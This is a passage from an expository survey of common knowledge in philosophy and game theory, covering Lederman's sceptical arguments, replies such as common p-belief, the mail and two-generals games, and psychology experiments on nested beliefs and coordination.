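Thomason regards objections like Lederman's as sceptical and thinks they need a philosophical answer rather than a technical one. Sbardolini makes a related point about the general doubt that people could ever be justified in believing they have common knowledge. He says that in a normal situation with little at stake, we can ignore far-fetched possibilities when we judge what people know, including what they know about each other.

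This is a good answer to someone who asks how Columba can be sure that Roman isn't a rock. It is less effective against the argument about the mast, which doesn't rely on far-fetched possibilities. Roman knows that the mast doesn't look 97 cm tall to Columba. He only has to leave open a difference of 3%, which is hardly abnormal, since people misjudge a difference of that size one time in five. An anti-sceptic still has to say which step of the argument fails. Claiming that there is a gap in the series does that, but a general willingness to ignore odd possibilities doesn't.

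### Ideal people who see alike

Sbardolini accepts that the argument is valid and that similar reasoning shows ordinary people don't have common knowledge. But he thinks the ideal-reasoner principle is true and the ignorance premise is false. On his view, when something looks a certain way to an ideally rational person, that person knows it doesn't look even slightly different to another ideally rational person.

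His reason is that this treats several problems alike. Unreliable messages, the sailboat and Aumann's theorem about disagreement all seem to show that a fact can be public without being common knowledge. Each argument has possible answers, but most don't carry over to the others. Sbardolini objects, for instance, that Immerman's gaps don't answer the argument from disagreement. If ideally rational people are never ignorant of each other's minds and never disagree, all three arguments fail for the same reason. The arguments still succeed for us, because we are sometimes ignorant of each other's minds and do disagree.

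These people would be very unlike us. Sbardolini compares the theory about them to the physics of a boiling teapot. A physicist can falsely assume that the pot contains infinitely many molecules and still correctly describe how water turns into vapour, because the change depends on temperature and pressure, not on the exact number of molecules. He suggests that economists studying coordination can likewise assume common knowledge, because it doesn't matter how many levels of knowledge people have.

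Sbardolini's ideally rational people have consistent preferences, believe what follows from their beliefs, revise their probabilities correctly and choose whatever they expect to be best for them. But Roman and Columba can do all of this and still misjudge heights by 3%, because better reasoning doesn't improve eyesight. To reject the ignorance premise, Sbardolini has to add that ideal people also know exactly how things look to each other, and nothing in his list of rational abilities supports that addition. His complaint against Immerman is also weak, since a reply to one argument can be correct without answering a different one.

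His proposal is more persuasive as an account of what economists' models describe. But then Lederman gets most of what he wanted, because Sbardolini says that theories about ideally rational people don't lead to predictions about our behaviour. We would need another theory to explain why two real contestants press their buttons.

### Reasons that survive the steps

Bozdag and Roy also accept that Roman and Columba don't have common knowledge, in the traditional sense, that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They take no position on Lederman's stronger claim that nothing is ever common knowledge. They aim to explain how the height can be public anyway, using David Lewis's unlimited levels of reason to believe.

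They propose the players' situation on the stage as Lewis's basis, since each has a clear view of the boat and of the other's face. This situation gives both players reason to believe, at every level, that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They argue that this is consistent with Lederman's steps because a player can have reason to believe something without ruling out that it is false.

They use a model to show the consistency. It ranks states by how plausible each player has reason to think they are. A player knows whatever holds in every state she can't rule out. She has reason to believe whatever holds in the most plausible of these. Suppose the margin of error is 9 cm. At the actual state, neither player can rule out that the mast is 291, 300 or 309 cm tall, but 300 is the most plausible for both.

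If we follow what the players can't rule out, we can go from 300 cm to 291, then to 282, and reach 93 after 23 steps. So it isn't common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But the players do have reason to believe, at every level, that it is 300 cm tall. The actual state is the most plausible one for both of them, so we never leave it when we follow what they have reason to believe.

The margin of error is also public, so Roman has reason to believe that if the mast were 102 cm tall, Columba would have reason to believe only that it was between 93 and 111 cm. This doesn't conflict with his reason to believe that she has reason to believe it is taller than 100 cm, because he has no reason to believe that the mast is 102 cm tall.

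Whether Lewis's conditions can all hold depends on what counts as a reason to believe. In the model, the players have reason to believe that the mast is exactly 300 cm tall, although they can't rule out 291. If looking at the mast supported only the claim that it is between 291 and 309 cm tall, Roman would have no reason to believe that it isn't 291. And if it were 291, Columba would have no reason to believe that it isn't 282. Lederman's steps would then begin again, and one of Lewis's conditions would have to fail. Lederman thinks that his premises are at least as plausible when we replace "knows" with "justifiably believes", so he might well raise this objection.

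Bozdag and Roy can answer that reasons come in different strengths, and that a person has reason to believe her best estimate even if she wouldn't bet much on it. This fits Lewis's notion, which never required certainty or truth. Roman also seems to have better reason to believe that the mast looks 300 cm tall to Columba than that it looks 291. But this answer makes public information quite a weak condition, because two people could have reason to believe a falsehood at every level. An account of what it takes for a fact to be out in the open would have to add that the fact is true.

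They present Lewis's notion as a better account of publicity, but not as a replacement for the traditional definition, which they consider very useful for studying how players reason about each other in games. They leave testing their account on cases such as the two generals to later work, though they expect it to help there.

### Whether public information is one thing

Lederman suspects that public information, which all these replies try to explain, is not a single thing. Philosophers introduce it with a few examples, such as a carnival in plain view and a remark in conversation, and then ask what state of mind the examples have in common. That question looked reasonable while common knowledge seemed to be the answer. Without that answer, he sees little reason to expect the same pattern of thoughts in people listening to each other and people looking around on a stroll. Even mildly difficult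 cases are hard to classify, because philosophers invented the term "public information". He thinks people can coordinate without public information by relying on their experience of what others have done in similar situations.

Nagel worries that this would leave us with several phenomena to explain separately instead of one. She also thinks it is easy to recognise the difference between knowing a fact together and merely knowing the same fact. Children across cultures start pointing things out to others early, and adults spend much of their time in conversations that seem to have no purpose beyond sharing what they know.

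Her alternative has no levels. She proposes that a group knows something in common when its members are jointly in a single state of mind, of a kind that can only be about truths. She compares this to how one person combines sight and touch and can judge more accurately with both than with the better one alone. In a conversation, the speaker offers something for both to attend to, and the listener's responses determine whether the pair accepts it. Lederman's steps don't apply to such a state because they go from what one person knows to what she knows about the other.

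Still, to decide whether to press his button, Roman has to judge whether he and Columba are united in this way. If she has looked away at the crucial moment without his noticing, they aren't, though everything seems the same to him. *Common Knowledge and Experience in Social Space* argues more boldly that people who perceive something together always know in common where it is, and that only a genuinely joint experience can give them this knowledge. This view offers a modest exception to Williamson's claim that there is no area of our lives in which all the facts lie open to us.

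But position varies as smoothly as height does. If the boat can seem to be a centimetre further left to Columba than to Roman, Lederman can repeat his steps until the boat is off the stage. So a defender of this view must explain why people who perceive a thing together can rule out even a one-centimetre difference in where it seems to be.

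## What weaker conditions can do instead

The arguments about messages and eyesight each describe a particular way in which players can be unsure of each other. A shorter argument needs only the fact that people are always slightly unsure of each other:

1. If a fact is common knowledge, every player knows that it is.
2. A player who has the slightest doubt about something doesn't know it.
3. Every player has at least a slight doubt about what the others know.

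If all three premises are true, nobody has common knowledge of anything. The first premise follows from the traditional definition. The third is hard to deny, since any student in the classroom could have been daydreaming when her classmate spoke. So the argument depends on whether knowledge requires certainty.

### Whether knowledge requires certainty

In the partition model, a player who gives any positive probability to a fact's being false doesn't know that fact, because her cell of the partition must contain a state in which it is false.

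In this model, a tiny doubt can eliminate common knowledge just as a large one can. In the harbour example where Bob has the better window and the boat is at berth 1, Ann and Bob have common knowledge that berth 5 is free. But if Ann thinks there is one chance in a million that Bob's window has fogged up, leaving him with his old view, we have to add the states in which it has. A path then leads from the actual state, through the foggy ones, to a state where the boat is at berth 5, so Ann and Bob no longer have common knowledge that berth 5 is free.

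Outside the model, the second premise is doubtful. We usually say that a woman knows her car is where she parked it this morning, even though cars do get stolen and she wouldn't bet her life that it's still there. If she doesn't strictly know this, then people know almost nothing even individually, and the problem isn't specific to common knowledge.

If we allow knowledge with a little doubt, however, the doubts can add up. Someone who is 99% sure of each of a thousand unrelated facts is almost certainly wrong about at least one, so it is hard to say that she knows them all together. The proof that players know when they have common knowledge combines infinitely many pieces of knowledge in this way. The argument from doubt therefore shows that the traditional theory allows for little doubt in what people know, though it doesn't prove that common knowledge is impossible.

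Thomason allows a belief to be certain relative to a particular decision. A commuter planning her day assumes that her car will start, without working out the probability that it won't, so for that decision the belief has a probability of 1. She could lose that certainty if the stakes changed. Thomason gives an example of his own. He normally believes that his accountant has received his email, but when he realises that he will pay a large fine if she hasn't, he stops believing it and asks her to confirm. If he then learns that the deadline has moved, he believes it again, although he has no new evidence that the email arrived. On this view, players can have common belief with certainty, but they may lose it as soon as a mistake would have serious consequences.

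### Belief with probability at least p

Another solution is to include the doubt in the definition. Time-limited common knowledge relaxes when players must know something, and we can similarly relax how sure they must be. A player p-believes a fact if she gives it a probability of at least p. Players have common p-belief in the fact if they all p-believe it, all p-believe that they all p-believe it, and so on without end. According to Lederman, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet first studied this notion systematically in 1989.

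In symbols, the event that player i p-believes F is

B_i^p(F) = {s : the probability of F, given P_i(s), is at least p}.

The event that everyone p-believes F, written E^p(F), is the overlap of these events for all the players. Common p-belief in F is the overlap of E^p(F), E^p(E^p(F)) and all the further levels.

As with common knowledge, we can look for a single event instead of checking every level. An event S is p-evident if everyone p-believes S whenever S holds, so that S ⊆ E^p(S). An event F is common p-belief at a state exactly when some p-evident event S holds at that state and everyone p-believes F whenever S holds.

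S lies inside E^p(F), so anyone who p-believes S must also p-believe E^p(F). Everyone p-believes S whenever it holds, so S also lies inside E^p(E^p(F)). Repeating this argument puts S inside every higher level, which is why such an event is enough. Conversely, if all the levels hold, we can take S to be the event that they do. Each level lies inside the one before, so a player who gives every level a probability of at least p also gives a probability of at least p to all of them holding together.

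Confidence stays at 90% or more at every level, rather than shrinking as the doubts multiply, because every level includes the whole of S and each player gives S at least 90% whenever it holds. In the harbour with the fog, let S be the event that the boat is at berth 1 or 2 and the window is clear. Bob is certain of S whenever it holds, and Ann's only doubt is about the fog. So they have common p-belief that berth 5 is free for any p up to 0.999999, although they have no common knowledge of it.

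Lederman warns in his survey that definitions which agree when p is 1 can differ when p is lower. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that Bob has heard some news and 90% sure that Cathy has, but only 81% sure that both have. If we check each chain separately, Ann meets the 90% standard for "Bob p-believes it" and for "Cathy p-believes it", but she doesn't meet it for "everyone p-believes it", which the definition above requires.

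### The mail game with one message

Common p-belief can be enough for coordination even when players know very little about each other. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna are again choosing between restaurants A and B, but this time their computers never reply to messages. If the chef is at B, Lizzi's computer sends a single message, which gets lost with probability e. Lizzi can't tell whether it arrived.

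They could plan for Lizzi to follow the chef, and for Joanna to go to B only if she gets the message. If it arrives, Joanna knows that both the chef and Lizzi are at B, so she goes there and gets 2. If it doesn't, the chef is probably at A and Lizzi with him, so Joanna does best at A. When the chef is at B, Lizzi gets 2 if her message arrives and −4 if it doesn't, for an average of

2(1 − e) − 4e = 2 − 6e.

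She would get 0 at A, so going to B is worthwhile when e is below 1/3. If e is 1/10, going to B is worth 1.4 to her. Over all the days when they might want to eat out, the plan gives Lizzi about 1.71 and Joanna about 1.90, while always going to A gives each of them 1.02.

When the message arrives, both players know that the chef is at B, but Lizzi doesn't know that Joanna knows it. So they have just one level of mutual knowledge. But whenever the message arrives, Joanna is certain that it has, and Lizzi gives its arrival a probability of 1 − e. Its arrival also implies that the chef is at B. The players therefore have common (1 − e)-belief that the chef is at B.

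This belief makes the plan safe but doesn't guarantee that the players will choose it. If each expected the other to go to A whatever happened, both would still go to A. It would help if Lizzi wrote the message herself and said that she was going to B. She would have nothing to gain by misleading Joanna, so Joanna would have good reason to believe her.

### Why more levels can be worse

With automatic replies, each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but Lizzi and Joanna never have common p-belief that the chef is at B for any p of 1/2 or more. To prove this, number the states by the total number of messages sent. Suppose a suitable p-evident event S exists, and let n be the smallest number of messages at which S holds.

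- If n is 0, Lizzi knows that the chef is at A, so she doesn't p-believe that he is at B.
- If n is 1, Joanna has sent nothing. She thinks it more likely that Lizzi has sent nothing either, in which case S doesn't hold.
- If n is 2 or more, one of the players can't tell whether the total is n or n − 1. She thinks n − 1 more likely, because it is the total if her own last message got lost. S doesn't hold there.

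In the last two cases, a player gives S a probability below 1/2 even though it holds, so S isn't p-evident.

| | One message, no replies | Automatic replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of knowledge that the chef is at B | one, if the message arrives | one for each message that arrives |
| Highest p for which they can have common p-belief, if e is 1/10 | 90% | 47% |
| The same, as e approaches zero | approaches 100% | approaches 50% |

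Going to B is worthwhile only if a player is at least two-thirds sure that the other will go too. A single message can make a player that sure, but automatic replies can't. One level was enough when the parking fee was 1 instead of 4 because the players then needed to be only one-third sure, and 47% is more than that.

The number of levels is a bad measure of how close players are to common knowledge because it counts the steps to a state where the fact fails, not how probable each step is. After seventeen messages, that state is many steps away, but at each step a player thinks the worse possibility is more likely. After a single message with no replies, that state is only two steps away, but Lizzi thinks the first step has a one in ten chance.

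Replies do harm here because a player can notice that one hasn't come. Lizzi remains 90% sure that her message arrived if the players don't use replies, but only 47% sure if they do and she hears nothing back.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that the lack of common knowledge matters only if players decide for themselves. Suppose two generals confirm each other's messages, any of which can get lost, but always follow orders. Their commander can order the first to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second to attack if he has received at least one message. The attack then fails only if the first message gets lost, however many confirmations follow. But if the generals decide for themselves, the first will be tempted to stay in camp when he hears nothing back. The second can foresee this, so the plan fails.

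Morris and Shin report a general result for players who do decide for themselves, in games with finitely many players and choices. If players could coordinate with common knowledge of the game they are in, they can coordinate approximately with common p-belief about it, as long as p is close enough to 1. Common p-belief is also necessary for this kind of coordination.

### Choosing when to stop

People rarely have to answer every message automatically. Rubinstein noticed that his result fails if both players are sure that there will be no more than some fixed number of messages. They can then plan to go to B if every message arrives. Whoever sends the last one expects no reply, so she learns nothing from silence and still believes with probability 1 − e that it arrived. With the payoffs above, this plan works if e is below 1/3, the same condition as for a single message.

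A large population that follows one of Binmore and Samuelson's plans, going to B after finitely many voluntary messages, would also tend to keep following it. Lederman's thesis explains why for the case where sending messages and attending to them each slightly reduce a player's payoff. If these reductions are small enough and nearly everyone follows such a plan, the few who do something else get lower payoffs. The same isn't true when nearly everyone ignores all messages.

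These results support common p-belief rather than making it unnecessary. They also suggest that the original mail game is a poor model of ordinary conversation, where people can decide that enough has been said.

### Large groups and many choices

Common p-belief is harder to achieve in a larger group. Suppose each member of a group has an independent 1% chance of missing an announcement. If everyone hears it, each member of a group of eleven is about 90% sure that all the others did. In a group of a hundred, each is only about 37% sure.

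In his probabilistic version of Lewis's account, Paternotte treats ordinary common knowledge as common belief with high probability. He argues that it is fragile because it can disappear as the group grows or the context changes. We could define it less strictly by requiring only that most people believe that most people believe the fact, and so on. This may be enough for a plan that still works if a few people are absent, but it wouldn't help the generals, who both have to attack.

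Having many possible choices causes a different problem. Suppose players choose from a continuous range, such as the time to arrive at a party, and each wants to be close to the others. The best time for everyone varies from day to day. Morris and Shin find that players with common knowledge of the best time can always choose it. In their example, if the players have only common p-belief about it, the only stable arrangement is to choose the same time every day, even when another time would be better, however close p is to 1. Languages and many other conventions also offer a huge range of choices, so common p-belief may help least with the cases that first interested Lewis.

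### Coordinating from experience

Lederman doubts that people need any such series of beliefs. He imagines an angel visiting each of two generals separately and telling him, truthfully, that the other will attack. The angel also gives each the false impression that the other has gone mad and will attack without thinking. Each general now has an excellent reason to attack, although neither knows what the other believes about him. If the angel instead announced to both of them that General B had received A's message, they would have common knowledge that it had arrived, but this would not resolve any doubt a general had about what the other would do.

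On this view, a player needs a good prediction of what the other will do. Lederman thinks people often get one from experience. Two people walking towards each other on a pavement usually avoid a collision, and a neighbour who passes the soup at dinner doesn't usually let go too soon. People learn that when some arrangement is obviously best for everyone, others tend to do their part. They can apply this to a new case without being able to say exactly how it resembles earlier ones, just as they can usually work out which dial controls which ring on an unfamiliar stove.

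In the game show with the sailboat, for example, both players can see that the mast is taller than the toy's, and they have looked back and forth between the boat and each other. In Lederman's account, each can expect the other to press because people who have checked in this way that everyone is paying attention usually do their part. Neither has to think about what the other believes. Even if it were common knowledge that the mast is tall enough and that both players are rational, each might still expect the other not to press.

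The same approach works in the mail game with automatic replies. Suppose e is 1/10 and Lizzi has sent two messages. Joanna has received the first and possibly the second. If Lizzi thinks 75% of people would go to B after receiving one message and 95% would after receiving two, she can be about 84% sure of meeting Joanna there, well above the two-thirds she needs, so she should go.

Lederman answers Rubinstein's induction by denying that people have common knowledge of each other's rationality, and the same answer applies to the two generals. If they have never met, each may suspect that the other is a fanatic who would attack whatever the danger, and no finite number of notes about their motives can remove this suspicion at every level. Two sensible generals can therefore attack together.

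But experience can't explain how people coordinated before there was any past behaviour to learn from. Lederman accepts that it also leaves open which features of a situation people treat as important. Without knowing those features, we can use the theory to explain almost any outcome after the event but to predict few in advance.

### Whether the risk makes a difference

Thomason objects that Lederman ignores risk when he says that the generals could sensibly attack after a few messages. If defeat would be a catastrophe and victory only moderately good, they should stay where they are. If defeat would be a minor nuisance and victory a triumph, the first general should attack without sending a message. For cases in between, Thomason thinks that if attacking isn't sensible before sending a message, no number of messages can make it sensible, because they give the general no more reason to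 believe that the other will attack.

Thomason therefore thinks the generals are in a quandary, and compares them to a nervous driver at a junction on a dark night. The driver looks left, then right, then left again, but can never see both ways at once. Eventually he decides that if the road was clear a second ago it must still be clear, and pulls out. Thomason thinks people who attack after thirteen messages do so for similar reasons, out of frustration or hope.

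He is right that nobody can name a sensible number of messages without knowing the stakes. But he assumes that messages are about as likely to get lost as to arrive. At those odds, even the one-message plan fails, since it requires e to be below 1/3. With a more reliable messenger, the first message does give its sender a new reason to expect the other to come. The complaint about risk also doesn't apply to Lederman's model of the mail game, which gives exact payoffs and probabilities. Its sensible players go to B because they expect to gain by doing so.

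Thomason also suggests that a general who attacks may have lowered his standards until he believes that he and the other general have a common belief. This could happen, but if we assume that it happens whenever people coordinate, no behaviour could count against the claim that coordination needs common belief.

### Whether p-belief is a safe retreat

Thomason doubts that anyone can develop a successful probabilistic account of common belief. Lederman objects more specifically that the arguments for common p-belief rely on a great deal of common certainty. A typical theorem assumes that the players are commonly certain of the payoffs, the probabilities they started with, each other's rationality, and the fact that each knows her own probabilities. The calculation for the single message assumes most of this too. We allowed Lizzi to doubt whether her message had arrived, but not to doubt what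 Joanna believes about e or about the parking fee.

Lederman argues that if players can be commonly certain of so much, they can also be commonly certain of some facts about eyesight, and his argument about the mast then also works against common p-belief. Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, and he thinks it equally likely to look taller or shorter than that to Columba. For any p above 1/2, there is a height slightly below 300 cm such that he doesn't p-believe that the mast looks taller than that to her. The same goes for her beliefs about him, so the steps lead downwards as before. A smaller p means shorter steps and more of them, but they still reach 100 cm, so the players don't have common p-belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

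Someone who wants to replace common knowledge with common p-belief could answer that people are never commonly certain of anything, including facts about eyesight. But she would then need to show that common p-belief is useful without assuming any common certainty, and Lederman knows of no convincing argument for this. Morris and Shin's result partly provides one, since it allows the players to be slightly unsure which game they are in. But we can only state the result within a model, and the players are commonly certain of whatever holds in every state of that model. We can add states for each further doubt, as we did for the fog, but the players in the larger model will still be commonly certain of some things.

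## What experiments show about nested knowledge and coordination

Theorists can assume that the players in a model are commonly certain of a fact, but real people may not be commonly certain of anything. Psychologists and economists have therefore tested how many levels of knowledge people can follow and whether they behave differently when a fact is public.

### How many levels people can follow

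In 1998, Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall told adults short stories and asked them what one character thought another character believed. The questions contained more and more nested clauses. The researchers also asked factual questions about the same stories to check whether people had just forgotten the plot. People made many more mistakes on the most deeply nested questions. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reviews research of this kind and puts the limit for adults at about four levels. Three-year-olds tend to fail tests about even one other person's false belief, and children master the next level at around five to seven.

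People may be able to follow fewer than four levels when common knowledge is between two people. Bolander and colleagues note that we can follow "Alice thinks that Bob thinks that Carol is contemplating…" more easily than a chain that keeps returning to the same two people, and with only two people, every chain that matters is of this harder kind.

These tests measure how well people handle nested sentences. The limit on how many levels people can follow shows that if they have common knowledge, they don't get it by working through the levels one by one. They may still have it, because a person can know infinitely many things without considering each one.

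Economists have measured how many levels people act on. In one game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Someone who expects the others to guess 50 on average should guess 33. Someone who expects them to reason this way should guess 22, and so on. If everyone's rationality is common knowledge, everyone guesses 0. First guesses cluster near 37, which *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) attributes to one or two steps of reasoning. But a high guess doesn't prove that a player can't reason further, because someone who could follow the argument to 0 should still guess higher if she thinks the others won't.

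Terri Kneeland's 2015 experiment measured beliefs about rationality more directly. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and her neighbour's. One player, Dan, has a choice that is best whatever anyone else does. Kneeland compared two versions of the game that differed only in Dan's payoffs, so that a different choice became best for him. His neighbour has a reason to change her choice only if she believes that Dan is rational. The next player has a reason to change his only if he believes that she is rational and that she believes Dan is. About 71% of subjects acted as if they were rational and believed that others were. About 44% went one level further, and 22% went at least one more.

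Kneeland's experiment supports Lederman's reply to the mail game. Rubinstein's conclusion about long exchanges of messages depends on many levels of certainty about rationality, but few of the subjects showed even three.

### The butcher and the baker

The best-known experiments on publicity come from Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers in a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns, which earned more if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would want to make hot dogs only on days when the price was high.

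Participants heard about the price from a messenger or over a loudspeaker. The table shows what a baker knew in each condition, along with the results reported in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), which gives one figure for the two middle conditions.

| What the baker knew | What the butcher knew | Tried to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The price was high | nothing about the price | about 15% |
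| Also that the butcher knew this | the price, but not that the baker knew it | about 50% |
| Also that the butcher knew that she knew | the price, and that the baker knew it | about 50% |
| A loudspeaker had announced it to both | the same as the baker | about 85% |

In a 2016 talk described in APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, Pinker gave similar figures of about 10%, just under half, and about 90%.

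Participants clearly distinguished an announcement from a private message, but they seem to have handled the middle conditions badly. In the second row, the butcher knows the price but doesn't know that the baker does. This puts him in the same position as the baker in the first row, and only about 15% of those bakers tried to cooperate. If a baker in the second row assumed that butchers behave like bakers, she should have expected to find a partner about 15% of the time. By the same reasoning, a baker in the third row should have expected to find one about half the time. Bolander and colleagues report that people in some experiments of this kind had trouble telling such levels apart, and that in the market game their willingness to cooperate didn't follow the payoffs. People who were estimating their chances and weighing the risk should have responded to both the levels and the payoffs.

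Thomas and colleagues conclude that people represent common knowledge as a "distinct cognitive category". The jump from 50% to 85% fits this conclusion, but it has other explanations. Nobody in the experiment had, say, ten levels of knowledge without an announcement, so the results don't show whether people need every level, a few more than three, or just a public announcement. Pinker accepts a similar point in a later paper, *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026). Corals release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon, without thinking about what other corals know. A public event might likewise make people want to coordinate without nested reasoning.

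In a 2019 review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker argue that people are "highly sensitive" to whether something is common knowledge. In one supporting study of embarrassment, which the APS article describes, participants sang Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges visible on a screen. Some participants thought the judges knew the singer could see them, while others thought the judges didn't know. Both groups were embarrassed, but those who thought the judges knew were much more so, even though the judges were a recording and behaved identically for everyone. This shows that people's feelings depend on more than whether others are watching, but the difference between the groups could come from one extra level of knowledge rather than the unlimited levels in the traditional definition.

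Pinker and James Lee asked readers directly about nested beliefs. In one of their stories, Michael drives Lisa home after dinner and either mentions the terrific view from his balcony or asks her to come over and have sex. When he hinted, readers became less certain with each further question about what one character thought the other was thinking, but when he asked outright, they stayed certain at every level tested.

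Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, extended this work to groups. Adults could contribute money to a shared fund that paid out only if total contributions reached a threshold. They contributed more when the threshold was common knowledge, because they were more certain that others would contribute. Children could use common knowledge to coordinate by age six, and certainty about what others would do again seemed to explain why. These results give some support to Lederman's view that a player needs only a good prediction of what the others will do.

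### Public announcements that do no better

Other experiments have found less benefit from publicity. In *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012), 90 students in Rome played a game in random pairs. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If both pick 7, each earns 13 points, and if both pick 1, each earns 7 points. A player who picks 7 while the other picks 1 earns only 1 point. After three rounds, some students got advice to pick 7.

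| How students got the advice | Students | Both players picked 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 16 | 13.8% |
| On their own screens | 30 | 27.3% |
| On their own screens, and each sent it to the other and learned that the other had read it | 26 | 52% |
| The experimenter read it aloud | 18 | 28.8% |

Reading the advice aloud should have made it common knowledge, but it worked no better than showing it privately, and much worse than an exchange of messages that gave only two levels of knowledge. The messages may have worked better partly because students saw them before every round but heard the announcement only once. In round 4, before any repetition, 80% of the students who exchanged messages already picked 7, compared with 60% of those who heard the announcement. But that is about 21 students out of 26 against 11 out of 18, and chance could easily produce such a gap.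 Sending the advice may also have felt like a promise to follow it.

The researchers also asked students to predict the average choice in round 4. They infer from the answers that students who saw the advice privately assumed that others had seen it too. Experimenters can't control how many levels of knowing that others know participants assume, even when they control what each participant is told.

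Devetag and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Chaudhuri and co-workers whose results also conflict. In the first, large groups reached the best outcome only when the experimenter read the advice aloud. They reached the worst outcome when everyone could read the advice and this was common knowledge. In the second, with groups of five that changed every round, neither method was enough, and only a larger bonus worked. In theory, both methods produce every level of knowledge, but they differ in how sure each player can be that the others were paying attention. A difference in their effects therefore fits common p-belief better than a count of levels.

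Such experiments even rely on an announcement to try to make their own rules common knowledge. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), for example, the experimenters told 606 students at Purdue University that "all participants will be given exactly the same instructions". Each student read this on a screen and had to trust that the others had read and believed it too.

### Coffee in the canteen

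The mail game is hard to turn into an experiment because participants have to keep track of a long exchange of messages. Bolander and colleagues designed the Canteen Dilemma, a game with a similar structure but no messages. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both get a heavy penalty.

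Arrival times create levels of knowledge, as berths do in the harbour. A player who arrives at 8:50 knows that she is in time for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 9:00. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both are in time. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that her colleague knows this. Arriving ten minutes earlier always adds a level, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both are in time. The only plan that never separates the players is for both to go to their offices every day.

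The researchers recruited 680 people online, who played in pairs for up to ten rounds, and 122 students, who played for up to thirty. Each online player started with a bonus of $10. Players also had to state how certain they were that their colleague would make the same choice, and a confident mistake could cost $9.21 in one round. Two players who always went to their offices and stated the highest certainty allowed would each have kept $9.80. Online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 14% of pairs finished ten rounds with any bonus left. Players chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50, and these shares hardly changed with experience.

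Afterwards, the researchers asked what time would be safe for going to the canteen if the players could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge.

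The answers suggest that few players saw the problem, although the first question may have led people to expect that a safe time existed. The researchers acknowledge that many people may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

The players' choices are weaker evidence of a mistake. Suppose a player arrives at 8:40 and knows how people usually play. Her colleague has arrived either at 8:30, when nearly everyone chooses the canteen, or at 8:50, when about half do. If these times are equally likely, her colleague will choose the canteen nearly three times out of four, so the canteen is the better choice for her too. The pair would do better if both always went to their offices, but neither can make that happen alone. A player who understood every level could therefore make the same choices as one who understood only two levels.

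Coordinating in this game is also unusually hard. Whatever cut-off time the players use, someone who arrives just before it thinks her colleague is as likely as not to arrive after it. The players can therefore have common p-belief that both are in time only for p up to 50%. People may coordinate much better when a public event gives them common p-belief with p close to 100%.

### Judging what other people know

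De Freitas, Huang and Pinker studied what people think others know separately from whether they decide to coordinate. In their first study, 60 people read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of the garden the two neighbours share. In the public version, Edward and Sally are in the garden together and both see the crash. In another version, only Edward is there, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that a car crashed and that Edward saw it. In a third, the roommate then tells Edward about the call, so each knows that the other knows.

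Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, how certain they were that Edward was having various thoughts. In the public stories, the average was 88 for a thought about the event itself, such as "A car crash just happened." It was 76 for thoughts with two nested clauses, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash," and still 73 for thoughts with six. In the other versions, participants were much less certain that Edward was having the most deeply nested thoughts.

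The researchers also wrote a thought with 18 nested clauses, too many for anyone to be expected to follow. Participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with instead of rating the thought. Art thinks that Edward and Sally know that they both know, however many clauses we add. Bart thinks they don't, and Hart sees no way to tell. For the public stories, 63% of participants agreed with Art, compared with 23% when Edward didn't know that Sally knew.

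The second study used cartoons, in case the wording of the stories had caused the difficulty. Its 57 participants watched two library guards see a student spill coffee. When the guards could also see each other, 89.5% of participants agreed with Art, compared with 17.5% when bookshelves hid the guards from each other.

De Freitas and colleagues interpret this in Lewis's terms, suggesting that people judge that those who witness a public event have reason to believe every level, including levels that nobody could put into words. The studies are small, but they are better evidence on this point than the market game because participants judged the nested thoughts directly. But a participant could agree with Art just because the event was clearly public, without having any view about the 18 clauses.

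The studies also can't show that the characters really have common knowledge. The researchers counted it as correct to attribute every level to people who witness an event together, which is the assumption that Halpern and Moses and Lederman challenge. (They say that they use "common knowledge" loosely, to include common p-belief.)

Participants also often attributed too much knowledge. Even when the guards couldn't see each other, the average rating for nested thoughts was between 30 and 36, when it should have been close to the bottom of the scale. The researchers made a similar mistake, which one of the three eventually noticed. The other two had wrongly assumed that Edward would be justified in a thought with two nested clauses when only Sally knew about his knowledge, so the team never asked about thoughts with only one.

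### Three readings of the evidence

People may hold the whole hierarchy implicitly, meaning that they can't recite it but would accept any level if they understood the question. The choice of Art fits this interpretation. The market game fits it less well, since people who had the levels in mind, even implicitly, should have noticed that a partner with less knowledge was less likely to cooperate. In the canteen game, players were slightly more certain the earlier they arrived, which could reflect some sensitivity to extra levels or only that they felt safer further from 9:00.

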